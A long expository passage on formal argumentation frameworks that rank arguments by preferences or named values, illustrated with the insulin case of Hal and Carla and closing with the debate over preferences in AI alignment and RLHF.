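The same group has adapted the method to assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments rest on explicit assumptions and the preferences rank those assumptions. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who uses a website to plan a journey. The site offers her a ground or air route, and she chooses ground. It infers that she prefers trains to planes, recommends a train next time, and gives her preference as the reason.

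An advantage of ranking assumptions is that one preference applies to every argument built on them, much as a ranking of values applies to every argument with those labels. But it adds an ambiguity. If two assumptions together support an attack on a third, and the user accepts the third, then at least one of the two must be weaker than the third for the attack to fail, but which one cannot be inferred from the verdict. Mahesar and colleagues list three possibilities, which are that the first is weaker and the second equal to the third, that the second is weaker and the first equal to the third, or that both are weaker. They leave out the cases where one is weaker and the other stronger, although the system they use, ABA+, would reverse the attack in those cases too.

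The example also shows how easy it is to infer too much. Mahesar and colleagues suggest that if the train company or the airline advertises air-conditioned vehicles, the site could learn that Alice prefers air conditioning. But in their formal version, both the train and the plane are air-conditioned, so her choice between them can't show whether she prefers it.

### Several judges

When people report different defeats, the test by Airiau and colleagues from the previous section can show whether they could share the same values and differ only in how they rank those values. If the shared attacks are unknown, it is enough to treat every reported defeat as an attack and assume there are no others. Each reported defeat must be an attack, and any additional attack would require everyone to have a reason to ignore it, since nobody reported it as a defeat.

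People may also know different arguments. If no two people share an argument, one value explains everything, so the test rules nothing out. The reason someone omits an argument also matters. Suppose that X and Y attack each other, X attacks Z, and Z attacks Y, and that someone reports only that Y defeats X. If they have never heard of Z, ranking Y above X explains the report. If they know about Z and accept both attacks involving it, a complete ranking would have to place X no lower than Z and Z no lower than Y, so Y could not rank above X. Airiau and colleagues mention that people may omit an argument because they regard its value as taboo.

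A group's joint judgement can fail the test even when every member passes it. Suppose three arguments with different values attack each other in a cycle, X → Y → Z → X, and each of three committee members recognises a different one of the attacks as a defeat. Each member has a consistent ranking. The first, for example, recognises only X's attack on Y and ranks X above Z and Z above Y. Each defeat gets only one vote out of three, so a majority rejects them all, which would require a circular ranking. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* shows that changing the share of votes required does not solve the problem, because for any fixed threshold a longer cycle produces the same failure. Combining the members' rankings of values always yields a ranking, but this requires knowing the members' rankings first.

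Verdicts from several judges can, however, together rule out a proposed labelling. Suppose one judge accepts {A, B, D}, a second accepts {B, C, D}, and both drop critical attacks. The second judge accepts both B and C although C attacks B, so this judge must rank B above C. If the judges share the same labels, B and C cannot both be labelled "property", even for the first judge, whose own verdict did not settle the question.

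No set of judgements can prove that B and C share a value. Airiau and colleagues show that whenever values shared between arguments explain a set of judgements, giving every argument its own value explains them too, provided that the judges may leave some values unranked. To find out whether B and C both concern property, an observer has to read the arguments or ask the judges for their reasons.

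## Where the order comes from and whether it can be argued about

A judge who ranks one argument above another may have a reason that has nothing to do with values. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, mention several places an order can come from:

- Specificity: birds fly but penguins don't, so the rule about penguins takes priority when the bird is a penguin.
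- Certainty: one source is more reliable than another.
- Priorities among rules: the law ranks some rules above others.
- Values or desires: someone deciding what to do cares more about life than about property.

Even a single source can give conflicting preference orders. *Argumentation with justified preferences*, a paper in *Argument & Computation*, lists three principles that lawyers use when legal rules conflict: prefer the rule from the higher authority, prefer the newer rule, and prefer the more specific rule. If a town passes a by-law that contradicts an older national statute, the first principle favours the statute and the second favours the by-law. A lawyer who relies on either principle has to explain why it applies rather than the other.

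### From rules to arguments

Most of these sources rank rules, premises or witnesses, so a reasoner needs some way to turn that ranking into an order over whole arguments. ASPIC+, which builds arguments out of premises and rules, offers two. Suppose two people argue about Hal as follows:

```
Take:    Hal feels faint
           r1: so he will die without insulin
           r2: so he may take Carla's
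Leave:   Carla paid for the insulin
           r3: so it belongs to her
           r4: so Hal may not take it
```

Nobody disputes the first line of either argument, but every rule has exceptions. Take and Leave attack each other because their conclusions are contradictory. A judge ranks the rules r3 > r2 > r4 > r1, putting r1 last because people feel faint for many reasons, and r2 above r4 because life matters more than property.

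The *last-link* principle compares only the last uncertain rule in each argument. Since r2 outranks r4, Take is stronger and Hal may have the insulin. The *weakest-link* principle compares all the uncertain rules. On one common test, an argument is weaker if it contains a rule that ranks below every rule in the other argument. Take contains r1, which ranks below both r3 and r4, so Leave is stronger. The two principles therefore lead to opposite verdicts from the same judge's ranking of the rules.

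Chen (2023) reports Modgil and Prakken's view that weakest link suits questions of fact and last link suits questions about norms. Hal's case involves both, because each argument starts with a factual step and ends with a normative one. Under last link, the doubt about Hal's condition has no effect. Under weakest link it counts, but only if r1 is ranked below r4, and it is unclear what it means for a medical generalisation to be weaker than a rule about property.

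If the judge uses the weakest-link principle, a PAF records only that Leave outranks Take. It records the same for a second judge, who is certain that Hal is dying but puts property above life. A blood test could change the first judge's mind but not the second's, and a machine that has only the order cannot determine whether a test is worth doing. The two judges illustrate why, as Prakken argues in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, a general model of preferences cannot leave the structure of arguments and the nature of attack unspecified.

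ABA+ builds arguments from assumptions and doesn't need an order over the arguments themselves. In *ABA+*, Čyras and Toni (2016) rank the assumptions instead and build the ranking into the definition of attack. An attack reverses direction if it relies on any assumption weaker than the one it targets. In their example, Zed hears Ann predict that the Dutch would vote to leave the EU and Bob predict that they would vote to stay. The assumptions that Ann is right and that Bob is right attack each other. Zed trusts Bob more, so the attack on Bob's assumption reverses to target Ann's, and Zed accepts only Bob's prediction.

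Čyras and Toni also consider what happens if Zed has no ranking but Dan says that one should always trust Bob. Trusting Ann is still a preferred extension. Dan has given Zed a reason to trust Bob, but no reason to trust him more than Ann.

### Arguments that attack attacks

An argument can sometimes replace a preference. Modgil and Prakken note that a reasoner can add an argument that the rule about birds does not apply to penguins, instead of ranking the rule about penguins above it. This makes the reason explicit. They hold that no ranking should block this argument's attack on the rule about birds, because the argument already expresses a preference for not drawing that rule's conclusion.

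Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, extended Dung's model so that people can argue about any preference. An extended argumentation framework is a triple (Args, →, D), where D lists attacks by arguments on attacks. If X attacks Y, an argument for preferring Y to X attacks that attack. Whether X defeats Y then depends on the set S of arguments that someone accepts:

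```
X defeats Y, given S   if and only if   X → Y and no Z in S attacks that attack
```

If X and Y attack each other, an argument for preferring X and an argument for preferring Y must also attack each other. Defence is more demanding than in Dung's framework. When a member of a set S defends an argument by defeating its attacker, S must also defeat every argument that attacks that defeat, and must protect these further defeats in the same way.

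Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate this with a disagreement about the weather in London:

- Dry: it will be dry, because the BBC forecasts sunshine.
- Wet: it will be wet, because CNN forecasts rain.
- Trust: the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- Record: statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
- Method: statistics are a better basis for the comparison than instinct.

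Dry and Wet attack each other. Trust attacks Wet's attack on Dry, and Record attacks Dry's attack on Wet. Trust and Record support opposite preferences, so they also attack each other. Without Method, there are two preferred extensions, {Dry, Trust} and {Wet, Record}.

Method attacks Trust's attack on Record. Nothing attacks Method, so the reasoner accepts it. Record then defeats Trust, Dry's attack on Wet fails, and Wet defeats Dry. The only preferred extension is {Wet, Record, Method}. The preference for Wet over Dry is now a conclusion of the reasoning, supported by a reason about reliability.

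The same method works for values. In the chain D → C → B → A, let Life-first be the argument that life outranks property, which attacks B's attack on A. Let Property-first be the argument for the opposite ranking, which attacks D's attack on C. These two arguments contradict each other, so they also attack each other. There are two preferred extensions:

```
{A, B, D, Life-first}
{A, C, D, Property-first}
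```

Apart from the added arguments, these are the verdicts of the two audiences in Bench-Capon's framework, and both contain A and D. The grounded extension is only {D}, because A needs the support of either Life-first or C, and C needs Property-first. A machine that has not yet ranked the values should therefore use the arguments that the preferred extensions share, because the grounded extension alone would not settle whether Hal was justified.

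The first extension contains both B and A, although B attacks A. Modgil's definition allows this because the attack goes only one way and the extension includes a reason why it fails. Modgil and Prakken later adopted a stricter rule for ASPIC+, where no extension may contain two arguments if one attacks the other, even if the attack fails.

Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to translate any VAF in this way. They add an argument for each possible comparison between two values, and above these an argument for each complete ranking. An argument is then objectively acceptable exactly when every preferred extension contains it. With three or more values, the arguments for complete rankings prevent the separate comparisons from forming a cycle. Five values require 20 comparisons and 120 rankings, so the full construction is practical only when there are few values.

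They also prove that the attacks on attacks are dispensable if the arguments form levels and each level attacks only attacks on the level below. One can then rewrite the whole framework as an ordinary Dung framework by replacing each attack with a chain. B's attack on A becomes:

```
B → "B is not acceptable" → "B defeats A" → A
                                  ↑
                              Life-first
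```

If Life-first is in, "B defeats A" is out, so B no longer defeats A. Preferences are now ordinary arguments, and Dung's definitions determine which of them to accept.

This rewriting also helps with a problem that Searle raised, which is that people often work out how they rank their values in the course of deciding what to do. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a dialogue game in which rankings emerge from the argument. Their example is the cycle discussed earlier, in which Need attacks Replacement, Replacement attacks Ownership, and Ownership attacks Need. Every audience accepts Need, but earlier games for VAFs forced its defender to commit to a ranking anyway. The new game goes as follows:

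1. The proponent puts forward Need, and the opponent replies that Ownership defeats it.
2. The proponent claims that life outranks property, and the opponent claims the opposite.
3. The proponent withdraws that claim and argues instead that Replacement defeats Ownership.
4. The opponent could answer this only by saying that Need defeats Replacement, which is inconsistent with having just put property first.

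The proponent wins without ranking the values, and the opponent ends up committed to putting property above life.

### Preferences that depend on what else is accepted

People may also agree on several standards of comparison but disagree about which one applies. In *Argumentation with justified preferences*, a preference criterion consists of some preferences and a *guard*, which is a set of statements the reasoner must accept before using those preferences. The reasoner starts with the criteria that have no guard and works out the extensions. If every extension supports the guard of another criterion, the reasoner adds that criterion's preferences and repeats the process.

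One example is a cleaning robot that must choose which boxes to carry. It can carry box 4 together with box 1 or box 2, but it can carry box 3 only alone. Its first criterion is to prefer box 4 to box 3 if it is near the store where the boxes belong. Its second is to prefer box 1 to box 2 if it selects box 4.

| Round | Preferences in use | Remaining choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 and 4; 2 and 4; 3 alone |
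| 2 | box 4 over box 3 | 1 and 4; 2 and 4 |
| 3 | box 4 over box 3, box 1 over box 2 | 1 and 4 |

The robot is near the store whatever it chooses, so it can use the first criterion in round 2. Both remaining choices then include box 4, so it can use the second criterion in round 3.

A criterion can undermine itself if using it removes the arguments that supported its guard. The reasoner then has to drop the criterion in the next round, which restores those arguments, and the process never ends. The paper recommends stopping while the preference is in use, although the reasoner then relies on a preference it no longer has grounds for. Such loops cannot occur if every cycle of attacks has an even number of arguments.

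A guard specifies when a criterion applies but doesn't justify the criterion. The robot prefers box 1 because it is nearer to box 4, and carrying nearby boxes together saves energy. That reason appears in the paper's description of the example but not in the formal criterion. The robot could therefore defend its choice only by reporting that it had selected box 4 and that the rule for that situation favours box 1.

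Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran allow more general conditions in *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences*, where every set of arguments has its own order. A set is an extension if it is one under its own order. In their example, Sherlock Holmes knows that exactly one of two people committed a murder. The first has a motive and an alibi, and the second has neither. A motive alone would favour the conclusion that the first person did it. But Holmes gives alibis more weight, so the second person's guilt ranks higher in the order of any set containing the alibi. The only preferred extension contains the motive, the alibi and the conclusion that the second person did it.

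Modgil's framework handles this case less well. The motive and the alibi support opposite preferences, so they would have to attack each other, even though a person can have both. The modeller would need to add an argument that combines the two.

Conditional preferences can also reproduce VAFs. Each audience becomes an argument that attacks all the other audience arguments, and a set that contains exactly one of them uses that audience's order. Bernreiter and colleagues prove that an argument is objectively acceptable in the VAF exactly when it belongs to every preferred extension of the translation. The result uses dropping, as Bench-Capon does, but a modeller could choose another reduction. The translated framework contains no values, but as with a family of PAFs, someone needs values to choose the orders.

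If each set can have its own order, even the cautious rule may not give a unique answer. Suppose X attacks Y, and the set {Y} ranks Y above X while the set {X} has no preferences. Under reversing, {X} and {Y} are then both grounded extensions. Anyone who accepts Y thereby acquires the preference that protects Y, which might be reasonable for a personal commitment but is wishful thinking about a matter of fact.

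A machine may also lack information about how somebody else ranks the arguments. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, studies ASPIC+ with some preferences marked as uncertain. Listing the uncertain defeats as if they were independent loses information. If Take and Leave attack each other and the judge's ranking is unknown, at least one of them defeats the other, but the list would also allow for neither doing so. To model a person's unknown preferences, the machine therefore has to keep track of how the uncertain defeats depend on each other.

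Someone who cannot change a ranking may still be able to choose what gets ranked. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a team that wants approval for a change to a software service and has some influence over whether performance, reliability or finance reviewers assess it. Each argument in the paper's framework belongs to a perspective. An attack succeeds if the attacker's perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. Otherwise, the framework reverses it.

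In their example, the team wants argument t to be accepted, but another argument, a, attacks t from the same perspective. The only argument that attacks a is b, which also attacks t. While every perspective is active, no ranking gets t accepted. If the team can switch off the perspective that a and t share, a's attack fails. A fourth argument, d, defeats b, so the accepted set is {d, t}. No VAF with the same attacks accepts exactly these two arguments, whatever the labels and the audience.

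That result depends on reversing blocked attacks. If they failed instead, the outcome would be {a, d, t}, which an audience could also reach if each argument had its own value. Reversing also seems unfair here, because a is rejected although nobody has answered it. Either way, the team gets t accepted without changing the ranking, so preventing manipulation requires controlling which perspectives count as well as how they rank.

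### Arguing about what a value means

Two people can both want a house that is fun to live in and still choose different houses, because one thinks fun means living near bars and friends and the other thinks it means living near nature. As with the two doctors who disagreed about health, a VAF cannot represent this disagreement, and neither can the formal version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme from 2006. That version uses a table that records whether each change of state promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. With ten states and five values, the table has 500 entries, and people who disagree can only point to the entries where their tables differ.

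*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, treats a value as an order over outcomes and breaks it down into simpler orders so that people can argue about it. The first house buyer in its example breaks comfort down into quietness and size, and size depends on floor area. Each link is a rule with exceptions. For example, if one house is larger than another and size contributes to comfort, the larger house is presumably more comfortable. Other people can attack these links, for instance by arguing that a central house is no fun because the area is noisy.

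The first buyer compares staying in a suburban house with paying $220,000 for one downtown. Moving would be more fun, but staying is cheaper and more comfortable. The buyer ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort, so the argument from cost defeats the argument from fun, and the buyer stays. The buyer would stay even if moving cost only one dollar more, because the method ignores the size of differences, as van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge.

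In the case of Hal and Carla, the meaning of property could matter more than its rank. If respecting property means never taking anything without permission, Hal's action demotes it. If it means leaving owners no worse off, replacing the insulin in time might be enough. Two people who both rank property first could therefore disagree about whether B is a good objection.

Their framework also allows an argument to appeal to several values, and it ignores any value that two opposing arguments share. This gives a sensible result for R, the argument that Hal should leave the insulin because it is Carla's and she may need it to survive. R appeals to property and life, and A appeals only to life. With life set aside, A has no value left to outrank property, so R's attack succeeds for every audience. No audience can therefore dismiss the threat to Carla's life just because R also mentions her property.

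Values can also affect which arguments people make in the first place. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, use them to select each agent's premises and rules. In a Value-based Reasoning Framework, an agent sets a minimum score for each value and gives each proposition a score for each value. A proposition that falls below any minimum fails the test. In one of their examples, two agents consider a proposition and two values:

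| | Minimum for first value | Score | Minimum for second value | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | keeps it |
| Second agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | rejects it |

The second agent removes the proposition from its premises, discards the uncertain rules that use it and adds its negation as a premise. Each agent then builds its own arguments in ASPIC+, with no preference order. The agents can still agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. In another example, two agents both accept d because they reject c, which counts against d. But each rejects the premise the other uses against c, so they do not agree on any argument that defends d.

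Adding the negation seems a mistake when the agent's objection is moral. Wallner and colleagues mention an argument for killing half of humanity to prevent overpopulation, and say that someone could accept its premises as true and still reject it as illegitimate. But their method makes the agent deny whatever fails the test. An agent that cared strongly enough about property could deny that Hal will die without insulin. Bench-Capon ruled out this kind of wishful thinking by ranking fact above every value, whereas Wallner and colleagues protect only the premises the modeller has classed as certain.

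The values in this system are also private. Other agents see the resulting arguments but not the scores behind them, so the values shape what an agent argues but give other agents no reason to accept it. An extended framework without value labels could be more open if its users stated their reasons for each preference.

### What a preference argument has to contain

A preference-based framework can therefore recover reasons if it admits arguments about preferences, but someone has to put the reasons into those arguments. Modgil's framework does not use their content, so the bare statement that A is stronger than B attacks B's attack on A just as Life-first does, and either one is enough to defend Hal's argument.

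If someone adds W, the earlier objection that Hal would have to break a window, the bare statement does not cover it. The claim that life outranks property does, because it names two values and people can recognise that W concerns property.

A general reason does not have to name a value. Hal's defender could say that A outranks B because Carla can replace her insulin, whereas Hal's death would be permanent. The defender could answer W with the same reason, since Carla can replace a window. The reason also partly explains why life should come first in this case. Unlike the claim that life outranks property, however, it would not help if Hal had to destroy something irreplaceable.

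Modgil and Bench-Capon allow further levels of argument about questions such as why permanent losses matter more. But a finite framework has a top level, where no argument can break a tie by attacking an attack. If Hal's defender and Carla's defender still disagree at that level about whether life or property comes first, the framework can only identify the two positions and the conclusions they share.

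## Whether a ranking without named values can be ethical reasoning

Whether a machine loses anything by ranking A above B without a reason such as "life outranks property" depends on what people want the ranking to do. A ranking of arguments could stand in for values in any of four senses:

- It gives the same verdicts on the arguments at hand.
- It extends to new cases as the values would.
- It justifies a verdict to someone who asks for a reason.
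- It lets other people criticise the ranking or come to share it.

It is easy to prove one of these and conclude another.

### The same verdicts

The argument that a ranking is enough to reproduce verdicts has three premises:

1. Under a given reduction, only the attacks and the comparisons between arguments affect which arguments a reasoner accepts.
2. For one audience, value labels affect the result only by producing those comparisons.
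3. Some order over the arguments yields exactly the same comparisons, as Kaci and van der Torre proved.

It follows that replacing the value labels with the order changes no verdict. The verdicts don't depend on what the values are, either. If we write "v1" for "life" and "v2" for "property", every audience accepts the same arguments as before. An early paper on VAFs by Bench-Capon and Dunne nearly does this, stating its theorems about values called red and blue because it helps to picture the arguments as coloured points. Even "fact" could be renamed, since the rule that every audience must rank it first would work equally well for a value called v0.

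The formalism therefore gives the word "life" no moral content. A VAF records that A and D share one label and that B and C share another. Readers supply the moral content because they know what the words mean.

Amgoud and Vesic point out that an argument may be stronger because its information is more certain or because it promotes a more important value. An abstract preference order covers both cases, and they class the value-based argumentation framework (VAF) as a particular case of the preference-based argumentation framework (PAF). Anything they prove about PAFs therefore holds regardless of why one argument is stronger than another, which is a good reason to work with preferences directly.

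With an order, people also don't have to agree on a list of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that researchers have used many lists for different problems. Some come from psychology, such as Schwartz's theory of basic values or Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but lists made up for a single problem remain common. In one of their own examples, a farmer must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. The farmer's values are keeping the chicken, keeping the seeds, making progress and having the dog for company, though few people would call keeping the seeds a fundamental good. An order also works for an argument that serves several values, such as R, which appealed to both Carla's property and her life. Someone can rank R against A without deciding which of the two values counts.

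One objection is that right answers don't show ethical reasoning, since a pupil who has memorised the answers to a test gives the same ones as a pupil who can do the sums. A defender of preferences can accept this and reply that some jobs only need the answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers rely on preferences far too much, but still accepts them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, in these tasks.

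### New cases

A new case often brings a new argument, which a ranking of the old arguments does not include, as the objection about the broken window showed. A machine can use a reason such as "life outranks property" to rank the new argument, so it seems to need the reason as well as the ranking if it has to deal with new cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Beauty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. They argue that a machine without information about why people prefer what they do is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways the people would endorse.

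The weak point is the assumption that only a reason can extend a ranking to new arguments. A program could instead learn which features of past arguments went with a high rank and rank new arguments by their similarity to past ones, without naming a value such as life. That may work well if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

A ranking without named values can fail as ethical reasoning because two people can rank the arguments alike for different reasons. Suppose Hal is too ill to act, and his nurse has to decide whether to take Carla's insulin for him. One nurse, Ruth, ranks A and D above B and C because she cares more about life than about property. Another nurse, Owen, has the same ranking because he would go to prison for letting a patient die but would only pay a fine for taking the insulin. Ruth and Owen accept the same arguments whichever reduction they both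 use, and a program trained on their decisions would learn the same order from each.

Now suppose nobody would find out that Owen had let Hal die, but a camera in Carla's hall records anyone who takes her things. Ruth's ranking stays the same, but Owen's reverses because only the theft can now get him into trouble. The table shows which arguments each of them accepts if failed attacks are dropped.

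| Case | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Owen risks prison for a death and a fine for theft | {A, B, D} | {A, B, D} |
| Owen risks only the fine for theft | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| As above, and nobody can pay Carla | {A, B, D} | {B, D} |

Owen gives Hal the insulin even when Hal's death would go unnoticed, because paying Carla avoids the fine. Ruth and Owen disagree about saving Hal only when nobody can pay, which removes C and leaves no reply to B. So an observer could watch both nurses for a long time, including in some cases where Owen doesn't fear prison, before seeing a difference that mattered to a patient.

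Value labels would not necessarily have revealed Owen's motive. An honest modeller would label all four of his arguments "avoiding punishment". But attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed, so the VAF would give {B, D} even in the original case, where Owen accepted A. To get his verdicts right, the modeller would have to use "heavy penalty" and "light penalty", which are amounts of one thing and not two values. Labelling his arguments "life" and "property" would predict his verdicts correctly in the original case but not once the penalties changed. Nothing in the VAF would reveal the mistake, because a label is a claim about someone's reasons and the formalism includes no test of whether that claim is true.

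Preferences do better here than one might expect. A machine that copied Owen's original ranking without his motive, and kept that ranking fixed, would go on saving patients after Owen had stopped.

A fixed ranking of arguments is dangerous when there is good reason to change it. Bench-Capon and Modgil's *Rules are Made to be Broken* uses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which bollards keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people using it. If one of those people has a heart attack, the bollards also block the ambulance. A machine that always ranked the argument for keeping vehicles out above any argument for driving in would also keep the ambulance out. A machine that represented safety as the rule's purpose could infer that safety now favours letting the ambulance through.

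Bench-Capon and Modgil add that punishment discourages people from breaking a rule when they should, and that those who obey only out of fear of punishment may break it without good reason when they expect to get away with it. A driver like Owen might keep the ambulance out of the park by day but take a shortcut through it at night.

An old English property case raises the same problem without any bad motive. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon tell it, Keeble rented a duck pond, lured ducks to it and shot them for sale. A man named Hickergill frightened the ducks away out of malice, and in 1707 the court found for Keeble. Some scholars think Keeble won because he was doing economically useful work, and others because he was on his own land. Both readings rank Keeble's side higher, but they give different results in an 1844 case, in which a commercial fisherman called Young spread his net in open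 water. Young was earning a living too, but he didn't own the sea. Someone who knew only that Keeble's argument had outranked Hickergill's could not tell whether the earlier decision helped Young.

### Justifying the verdict

Someone who loses a case, or whom a machine refuses treatment, can ask why. Perelman's view of judges, which Bench-Capon adopts, gives an argument that a bare order can't provide an answer:

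1. A decision that other people have to live with needs a reason, and the reason must be something other than the decision.
2. If B attacks A, the claim that A outranks B amounts to the claim that B's objection fails.
3. Whether B's objection fails is exactly what the parties disagree about.

A judge who tells Carla that A outranks B has only repeated the ruling. Bench-Capon requires the judge's preference to be rational, "or at least capable of rationalization", and proposes to meet this requirement by appealing to the values the law protects.

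The argument applies only where the preference order itself blocks an attack, as it does when Ruth ranks A above B and so accepts A despite B. In other cases, a PAF can give a proper reason without a value label. Someone who ranks B above A may still accept A because C defeats B, and can tell Carla that her rights are safe because Hal will pay her.

A defender of preferences can also object that "life outranks property" is itself a ranking without a reason. That is true, but a judge who relies on it is committed to a view about the broken window, the cabin in the blizzard and any other case that sets a life against someone's belongings, while a judge who says only that A outranks B is committed to nothing outside this dispute. If the judge who cited life over property decided one of those other cases differently last month, Carla's lawyer can point that out.

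Bench-Capon's phrase "capable of rationalization" is a weak requirement, because a judge can meet it by finding a reason after reaching the decision. Owen could tell a court that he took the insulin to save Hal's life. That would justify what he did, although it wasn't why he did it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar allowance when they note that some psychologists doubt whether reasons usually cause actions, and that reasons can justify actions either way.

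The best reason for an act need not be the one that predicts what the agent will do next. A court reviewing what Owen did may need only a reason that stands up to criticism, but a hospital deciding whether to leave him alone with patients needs to know his actual reason. Value names that a designer attached to a machine's rankings afterwards might satisfy the court but would not help the hospital.

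Justifying a change of ranking is harder still, and named values offer only limited help. Courts do change their minds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1972 that respect for precedent "would bow to changing values". If a court reverses its ranking of two arguments, the old and new rankings don't explain why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that modelling the rejection of slavery as a change of preferences makes it look arbitrary, although people had moral reasons for it. But a VAF would show only that people had reversed their ranking of two values. The reason for the reversal would have to come from an argument about those values.

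### Criticism and persuasion

People also need reasons to change one another's minds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that persuasion depends on the listener's ranking, so the arguments that convinced the speaker may be useless. The speaker first has to find out what the listener cares about. If no argument works under the listener's ranking, the speaker has to argue for a different ranking before returning to the subject. They contrast this with deliberation, where nobody's ranking has special authority and the participants look for one they can all accept.

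The case for naming values is that a critic needs something to deny. When an argument appeals to a value, a critic can deny that the action promotes the value, that the value deserves any weight, or that it outweighs the values on the other side. When a critic sees only that one argument ranks above another, they can reply only by asserting a different ranking, and two people who just assert opposite rankings are no longer arguing.

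A ranking without named values can hide the reasons behind it. Suppose a landlord ranks the argument for letting a flat to Smith above the argument for letting it to Jones. The ranking is the same whether the landlord trusts Smith's references more or wants to keep the building white. If the landlord labels the argument for Smith "racial purity", a critic can ask the sixteenth of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions, whether the value is legitimate, and demand its removal from the list of values.

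A landlord who ranks applicants by race will label the reason "good references", so rankings can be more useful than stated values. An auditor can send the landlord pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's race, and see whether the order changes. This test works even if the landlord hides the bias or is unaware of it.

But the auditor has to think of race before making up the pairs. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about integrity. To find out whether someone values it, an interviewer might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, or about keeping a promise under pressure. Only an interviewer who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. So the auditor needs an account of the values at stake, even if the landlord never gives one.

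Labels are also open to dispute when everyone is honest. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the fable in which a grasshopper sings all summer and then begs food from an ant who has worked. They consider several ways to label the ant's choice:

- Refusing promotes the ant's pleasure, and giving saves the grasshopper's life.
- Refusing promotes justice, because the grasshopper knew winter was coming, and giving promotes mercy.
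- Giving promotes justice, because the ant enjoyed the singing and owes something for it.

Bench-Capon and Modgil use the test, taken from earlier work, that nobody should rank their own lesser values above other people's more important ones. By this test, the ant may not put its pleasure above the grasshopper's life. But if the ant refuses for the sake of justice, its position looks much more respectable, although the grasshopper starves in both cases.

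People can use labels to make any choice look justified, but each label here depends on a claim that others can dispute, such as whether the ant enjoyed the singing. Nobody could apply the test about other people's values to a bare order, because it doesn't include whose interests an argument serves, or to a VAF with values called v1 and v2. The names help in both criticism and persuasion because people understand them, even though they don't affect the calculation.

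### Values that resist ranking

People sometimes can't rank what they care about, though both sides have assumed so far that they can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good.

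A small improvement to one option distinguishes incomparability from a tie. Let Stay be the argument for staying, Leave the argument for emigrating, and Leave+ the argument for emigrating to the same country with a slightly better-paid job. If Stay and Leave were tied, the extra pay would make Leave+ stronger than Stay. If someone can't compare freedom with security, Leave+ is still stronger than Leave, but Stay remains incomparable to both.

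The person can do only one of these things, so all three arguments attack one another.

| Framework | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|
| PAF, Stay incomparable to Leave and Leave+ | {Stay}, {Leave+} |
| PAF, Stay tied with Leave | {Leave+} |
| VAF, freedom and security unranked | {Stay}, {Leave}, {Leave+} |

The PAF with incomparable arguments gives the sensible answer, which is to stay or take the better job. The VAF also allows the worse job, because Leave and Leave+ both promote security and so each defeats the other. But the VAF identifies the hard choice as one between freedom and security. A machine could use this information to ask the person what life without a vote would be like for them. The order alone wouldn't show whether the person had struggled with the choice or never considered it.

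Many decision theorists accept that a rational person can have such gaps, but the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that they leave people open to exploitation. Someone who holds the better job offer might swap it for staying, and then swap staying for the worse offer, because they rank staying neither above nor below either offer. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the person worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, drawing on work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that people can protect themselves by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

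Critics answer that an agent who plans ahead in this way behaves as if it had picked a complete ranking at the start, so leaving the ranking incomplete makes no practical difference. That may be right about agents acting for themselves, but the objection matters less for a machine that advises or acts for someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a machine might complete the ranking on its own and steer people towards careers or forms of society that they had not come to prefer. This seems a good reason to leave a machine's ranking incomplete, whether or not it names values.

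### The dispute over preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended or as they should, have a parallel dispute about preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the first model to score well by that prediction.

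Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for a cluster of four assumptions behind such methods: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents should maximise expected utility, aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. A standard model of how people choose is

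```
P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])
```

P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the utility they expect from it, and β measures how reliably they choose the option with the highest expected utility. They almost always choose that option when β is large, and choose at random when β is zero.

Choices alone don't determine the preferences in this model. If we reverse the signs of both β and U, their product stays the same, and so does every probability. The same behaviour therefore fits a person who usually picks the option they like best and a person with opposite preferences who usually picks the one they like least. Researchers rule out the second by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That is surely right, but we can't infer it from the choices. Just as the same choices fit different preferences, the same preferences fit different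 reasons, as with Ruth and Owen.

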